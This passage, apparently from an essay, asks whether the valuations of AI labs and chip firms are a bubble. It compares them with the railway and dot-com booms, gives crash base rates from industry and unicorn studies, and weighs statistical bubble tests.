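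The model also can't justify every price, although uncertainty makes high prices easier to defend. An investor who thought a company equally likely to grow 75% a year for ten years or not at all would pay as much as one who was sure it would grow 63% a year over the same period. That is a reasonable way to value one start-up, but it is much harder to believe that half of a 400-company industry would grow 75% a year for a decade.

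If the model is right, a fall in AI share prices could mean that investors have become surer that AI will transform the economy. Taking the fall as a sign of longer timelines would then be backwards.

### How the AI labs compare

The greatest difference between the AI labs and the internet companies of 2000 is how much the labs already sell. OpenAI and Anthropic together have a run rate about 29 times the yearly sales of all 50 online sellers. The labs therefore need much slower growth to justify their prices:

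| | Starting yearly revenue | Growth that prices required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1845 | £6m | 39% a year for 7 years | 14% a year |
| 50 online sellers, February 2000 | $4.5bn | 69% a year for 10 years | US online retail grew about 20% a year |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, November 2026 | about $131bn | 24–42% a year for 10 years | Not yet known |

The range for the labs comes from Peterson's generous and strict assumptions. Under the strict ones, the labs need slightly faster growth than the railway investors were counting on, and for longer. But the labs sell to the whole world, and the $4.3 trillion they would need is about 3% of today's world output. The railways would have needed more than a tenth of Britain's output.

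Ofek and Richardson's method gives a similar result. If the labs earned a 25% profit margin, Anthropic's listing price would be about 75 times annual profits and OpenAI's November price about 100 times, compared with 605 for the internet companies. For the same 16% return over the same ten years, Anthropic's profits would have to grow 32% a year and OpenAI's 36%. These rates are lower than Peterson's strict ones, mostly because they assume the labs already earn that margin. Only about one firm in fifty has grown that fast for a decade, so both labs would have to be exceptional, but not unprecedented, to justify their prices.

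Neither lab earns anything close to that margin. OpenAI's adjusted loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.09 per dollar of sales, compared with about 80 cents for the online sellers of 2000. Its cash burn has also exceeded its forecast by about as much as the railways' building costs exceeded theirs. Anthropic is much closer to breaking even.

Nvidia, the nearest equivalent to Cisco, looks much cheaper than Cisco did at its peak, when Cisco was worth about 29 times its yearly sales. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* reports that Nvidia sold $81.6 billion in a single quarter in early 2026, so its value of $3.3 trillion on 4 December was about ten times its yearly sales at that pace. But those sales depend on AI companies continuing to build data centres, and Cisco's sales fell when its customers stopped expanding.

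Investors sometimes seem to recognise that the labs are rivals. Anthropic's shares rose on 4 December when OpenAI's sales disappointed, unlike the competitors' shares that Haddad and colleagues studied. The merchants who funded the railways were experienced, like the labs' investors, and they forecast the next two years well. Today's investors can probably forecast the labs' sales for 2027 far better than those for 2036, which account for much more of the price.

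In all three booms, investors were right that the technology would matter, but many still lost money because the profits came late or went to somebody else. If OpenAI and Anthropic take until 2046 instead of 2036 to reach the revenue that their valuations require, buyers who wanted 15% a year will have paid roughly four times too much. The delay would also cost the labs more than it cost the railways, because a line that opened in 1847 could still carry trains fifty years later, while the chips in today's data centres will be obsolete within several years and the labs would have to keep paying for new ones.

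## How often steep valuations have been borne out

The railway, radio and internet booms are famous partly because share prices crashed, so they can't show how often a steep rise ends in a crash. Estimating that requires counting all steep rises, including little-known ones, and then checking how many crashed.

### Industries whose shares doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2017), in *Bubbles for Fama*, counted how often sharp rises in the share prices of American industries from 1928 to 2012 were followed by a crash. They were answering Eugene Fama, who argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify a bubble before it bursts. An industry with at least ten listed firms entered their sample in the first month when its shares had returned at least 100% over two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have returned at least 50% over five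 years, which excluded industries that were only recovering from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of 40% or more that began and ended within the next two years.

They found 40 such rises, 21 of which ended in a crash. They then repeated the analysis on 31 foreign stock markets from 1987 to 2012.

| Rise over two years | US industries that crashed | Foreign sectors that crashed |
|---|---|---|
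| Any two-year period, whatever came before | 14% | 24% |
| 50% or more | 20% | 36% |
| 100% or more | 53% of 40 | 50% of 107 |
| 150% or more | 80% of 15 | 67% of 51 |

A steep rise therefore makes a crash much more likely, but selling immediately would not have raised returns on average. The 21 American industries that crashed lost an average of 42% over the next two years, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%, so the overall average return was about zero, the same as the market's. Even the industries that crashed usually kept rising first, by an average of 30% over about six months. Health shares more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained over 65% a year for three more years. Average returns fell behind the market only after rises of 125% or more, and that shortfall was only marginally significant.

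The 40 cases are also not all independent, because several belong to the same boom. Cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities count as separate cases in the late 1920s, as do four computer and electronics industries in the late 1990s.

Crashes were more likely when an industry's shares had recently become more volatile, more of its firms had issued new shares, its youngest firms' shares had risen most, and the price rise had accelerated. They were also more likely when the whole stock market was expensive relative to its earnings. Greenwood and colleagues tested eleven characteristics, so a few could have seemed to predict crashes by chance. After a strict correction for this, three still predicted crashes in the American data: the acceleration, the rising volatility and the larger gains of the youngest firms.

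Sales growth didn't help predict which industries would crash, because those that crashed and those that didn't had both been growing fast. In the foreign data, faster sales growth went with lower returns afterwards. This weakens a common defence of the AI labs' valuations, that their sales are real and growing quickly. Strong sales distinguish the labs from the internet companies of 2000, but not from most industries whose shares have doubled and then crashed.

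AI companies seem to have risen in value fast enough to belong in the sample. *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026) reports that PitchBook's index of AI unicorns returned 118% in the year to June 2026, compared with 24% for a global share index. That nearly meets the two-year test in one year. But most unicorns are private companies whose prices change only when somebody invests or trades, so the 53% doesn't apply directly to them.

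### Private companies from the 2021 boom

The natural way to test a private company's valuation is to compare the figure from its last funding round with its value in a later listing or sale. Until 2021 the record looked excellent. *The Unicorn Puzzle* (Davydova, Fahlenbrach and colleagues, 2022) followed 639 American unicorns up to September 2021. By then 181 had listed or been sold, 21 had failed, and ten had raised money at much lower valuations. The 110 that went public in an ordinary IPO did so at a median of 2.6 times the valuation that first took them past $1 billion.

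Davydova and colleagues also write that all 181 companies beat the valuation in their last round, but this is hard to believe. They count 181 exits in total that weren't failures, and these should include Square, which listed 42% below its last private price.

They warn that the companies that exited may not be typical. Two-thirds of the sample was still private, and companies that are doing well find it easier to list, so judging all unicorns by those that listed introduces survivorship bias. The sample also ends near the top of the market, before interest rates rose in 2022 and investors cut what they would pay for companies with distant profits.

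Three later counts cover companies from the 2021 boom. PYMNTS's *Nearly 90% of 2021's Unicorns Are Now Valued Lower* cites prices from private trades on Forge. Walker (2025), in *Many 2021 Unicorns Were Wildly Overvalued What Happens Next*, uses records from Carta, which manages share registers for start-ups. Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins (2026), in *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker*, use PitchBook's worldwide database.

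| Companies | Checked in | What had happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 that reached $1bn in 2021 | December 2023 | Nearly 90% traded at lower valuations, about a third of them below $1bn | PYMNTS |
| 616 US companies worth $1bn or more at the end of 2021 | February 2025 | 14 had closed and 78 had listed or found a buyer. Of the other 524, 150 had raised money, 67 of them at a lower price | Walker |
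| 631 that reached $1bn in 2021 | March 2026 | 473 were still unicorns on paper, over three-quarters of them at prices from before 2023 | Granda and colleagues |

Among the companies in Walker's data that raised money again, 45% did so at a lower price. In 2019, the figure for late-stage companies was 11%. Another 374 companies had not raised again, so they had no new price, and 78 had exited. The share of all 616 companies that lost value could be anywhere from 13%, if every company in those two groups kept its value, to 87%, if every one lost value.

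The true figure is probably well above 13%, because a struggling company has good reason to avoid a funding round that would reveal a lower price. PitchBook records a fallen unicorn only when it raises money at a valuation below $1 billion. On that measure, only six rounds worldwide were at lower prices in the first half of 2026, while 828 unicorns had gone more than two years without a round. The Forge figure of nearly 90% may be too high, because it dates from the low point for start-up funding and the shares that staff sell privately lack the protections of those sold in a round.

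Granda and colleagues count 245 unicorns whose valuations have dropped below $1 billion since 2016, with a median loss of 67% from their peak.

Listings after the boom give a cleaner comparison, though for fewer companies. Two of the four unicorns outside healthcare that went public in America in 2024 listed below their last private valuation, according to PitchBook's *US VC-Backed IPO Expectations* (2025). BioCentury's *IPO step-ups becoming rare* (2025) counts 24 American biotech listings between January 2024 and September 2025, of which 11 were at or below the last private price. Fortune's *Startup down rounds are at a ten-year high according to PitchBook data* (2025) reports that almost every major listing in the second quarter of 2025 was below the company's peak valuation. The peak is a harder test than the last round, because some companies had already accepted a lower price before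 listing.

AI companies have done better so far. CoreWeave's last private round valued it at $19 billion in 2024, and it listed at $23 billion in March 2025, according to EquityZen's *What If the IPO Is Too Late?* (2025). By September 2025 it was worth $59.8 billion.

### WeWork, Klarna, Instacart and Facebook

| Company | High private price | Price at listing | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
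| WeWork | $47bn, January 2019 | About $9bn including debt, October 2021 | Bankrupt in November 2023 |
| Klarna | $45.6bn, June 2021 | About $15bn, September 2025 | Raised money at $6.7bn in July 2022 |
| Instacart | $39bn, March 2021 | About $10bn, September 2023 | Revenue roughly doubled between 2020 and 2023 |
| Facebook | About $44 a share, March 2012 | $38 a share, or $104bn, May 2012 | Under $18 in September 2012, worth $1tn in June 2021 |

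WeWork leased offices and rented out desks in them, but investors valued it like a fast-growing software company. SoftBank, now a large investor in OpenAI, set the $47 billion valuation, which almost no other investor accepted. When WeWork tried to list in September 2019, other investors wouldn't pay even half that, and SoftBank had to rescue it a month later at a valuation of about $8 billion.

When Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, went public, investors who bought in 2022 had more than doubled their money, while those who bought in 2021 had lost two-thirds of theirs. Whether it counts as a success therefore depends on which funding round an analyst uses.

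Investors who bought Instacart shares at $125 in 2021 expected people to keep ordering groceries online after the pandemic. Many did, and sales grew, but the shares still fell to $30, a paper loss of about three-quarters, because the investors had paid for much faster growth.

Facebook's staff and early backers sold shares on private marketplaces for years before it listed. Davydova and colleagues note that it went public when it passed a legal limit of 499 registered shareholders, so it had less choice of timing than the AI labs have had. It listed below the price of the last private trades, and four months later the shares had lost more than half their value. Sceptics doubted that Facebook could earn much from mobile users, but by the end of 2013 phones brought in more than half of its advertising revenue and the shares had passed their listing price. Shares bought privately at $44 were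 worth about eight times as much by June 2021.

A researcher counting failed valuations in September 2012 would have included Facebook, whose valuation later recovered. A fair count should therefore follow every company for the same length of time, and a short period will miss recoveries like Facebook's.

### Statistical tests for a bubble in AI shares

Economists also look for bubbles in the pattern of prices. Someone who pays more for a share than its future income justifies must expect to sell it for even more. If that buyer wants 15% a year, the excess itself has to grow by 15% a year, so a bubble should make the price climb faster and faster. The usual test fits this equation to a share price:

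$$y_t = \mu + \delta\,y_{t-1} + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the price on day $t$, $\mu$ is a constant and $u_t$ is the effect of that day's news. If $\delta$ is 1, the price wanders, and its level doesn't affect its next move. If $\delta$ is above 1, the price rises faster the higher it gets. The test estimates $\delta$ over many stretches of time and signals a bubble when the estimate is too high to be chance.

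Older versions of the test assume that a share's volatility is constant, so a turbulent period can look like a bubble. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) built a version that allows volatility to change, then ran it and an older test on twelve large companies connected with AI. The older test flagged eleven of them for the period since 2022, and the new one flagged six. Three bubbles, in Alphabet, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory-chip maker Micron, were still under way when the data ended in 2026. The Nasdaq index as a whole showed no bubble between 2020 and 2026.

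Even the six signals are fairly weak. The threshold flags about one ordinary share in ten, so one of the six could easily be a false alarm. Micron was the only company whose whole range of plausible values for *δ* lay above 1. The dates would also have misled a trader. Sarkar and Wells date the collapse of Nvidia's bubble to September 2024, but two months later the shares were at $147, up from about $18 in January 2023.

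A more basic objection is that a useful new technology can produce the same pattern. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection*, simulated markets with no bubble at all, in which a new technology raised the growth of dividends for some years and then faded. The technology adds this amount to the logarithm of a share's price:

$$\mathcal{T}_t=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\rho^{\,j}\,s_{t+1+j}$$

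Here $s$ is the extra dividend growth in each future period and $\rho$ is the annual discount factor, about 0.97. As the years with the most extra growth get closer, they are discounted less and the sum rises quickly. A standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 93% of the simulations for detrended prices and in all of them for the price-dividend ratio.

Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of technology from real prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with productivity, spending on information technology and patents between 2006 and 2019, subtracted what that relationship predicted for later years, and tested the remainder for bubbles. They found no sign of one in the index between 2020 and 2025, though they still found signs for Tesla and Apple.

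The subtraction can remove a bubble along with the technology's effect on prices, because high share prices make it easier to pay for data centres and research, and the method then counts that spending as a sound reason for high prices. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as proof that there is no bubble. For the dot-com boom, their method detects a bubble from December 1999 to March 2000, but only at a lenient threshold, and the signal disappears if the years used to estimate the relationship end in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990. Because the method barely detects that bubble, it gives little reassurance about AI shares.

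*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* recommends combining several methods because each has a different weakness. They include valuations, price tests, measures of hype, and curve-fitting to detect prices that rise faster than exponentially with increasingly rapid swings. The curve-fitting results are sensitive to the period an analyst chooses. The paper runs no tests itself, so its conclusion, "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", is a judgement about existing evidence. It rates private AI labs, AI application companies with thin profits, and speculative data-centre projects as the riskiest, and the leading chip companies as the least risky.

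Sarkar and Wells found several of their signals among chip companies, where, according to that paper, support from real earnings is strongest. The paper describes more risk at the labs, which hardly have enough prices to test. OpenAI's valuation has changed only a few times since March 2025, and Anthropic's shares had traded for about two weeks by early December 2026.

### What a base rate can show

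A base rate, the share of past cases that ended in a particular way, is a useful starting point for a forecast when little else is known, but it depends on which cases an analyst chooses. Two base rates could apply to AI. Among industries whose shares doubled, 53% then crashed, and among the unicorns of 2021 that raised money again, 45% accepted a lower price. Both rates measure how often investors lost money, not how often they were wrong about a technology.

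The distinction matters because prices often fall even when the technology does well. Suppose AI shares have an 80% chance of crashing if investors have overestimated how soon AI will transform the economy, and a 60% chance if they have judged it correctly. The 60% is a guess, but railway, radio and internet shares all crashed while the technologies went on spreading. Someone who thought both cases equally likely should then raise the chance that investors were wrong from 50% to only 57% after a crash:

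$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.6}\approx 57\%$$

Valuations can fall while AI capabilities advance. In the fall of 2022, investors marked down technology companies because interest rates had risen, and that November OpenAI released ChatGPT. A rise in price is also ambiguous. CoreWeave's value tripled because labs were renting more computers, which showed that the labs expected to need the computers but not that the spending would pay off.

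The comparison is harder still at this size, because only two private companies seem to have had a valuation above $1 trillion. SpaceX reached $1.25 trillion when it took over xAI in February 2026, but it paid in its own shares, so no outside investor put up cash at that price. OpenAI reached the same figure in November. Anthropic came close in May, at $965 billion. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, listed at $1.7 trillion in 2019, but private investors had never set a price for it.

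Anthropic and SpaceX both listed above their last private valuations. Even if half of all such companies failed to do so, two chosen at random would both succeed a quarter of the time. These two also aren't independent, since they listed during the same boom and Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. SpaceX's shares had fallen below their $135 offer price by 15 July, about a month after the listing.

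The closest comparison group of reasonable size is the 31 unicorns since 2016 that listed at more than $10 billion. Granda and colleagues report that only four of them beat a global share index over the next 180 days, and that the median company trailed it by 43.8%. More unicorns exited in 2021 than in any other year, so the slump that followed probably explains much of this underperformance. Lock-ups also tend to expire within those 180 days. For Anthropic, the 180 days end on 18 May 2027, the day after its last lock-up is due to expire.
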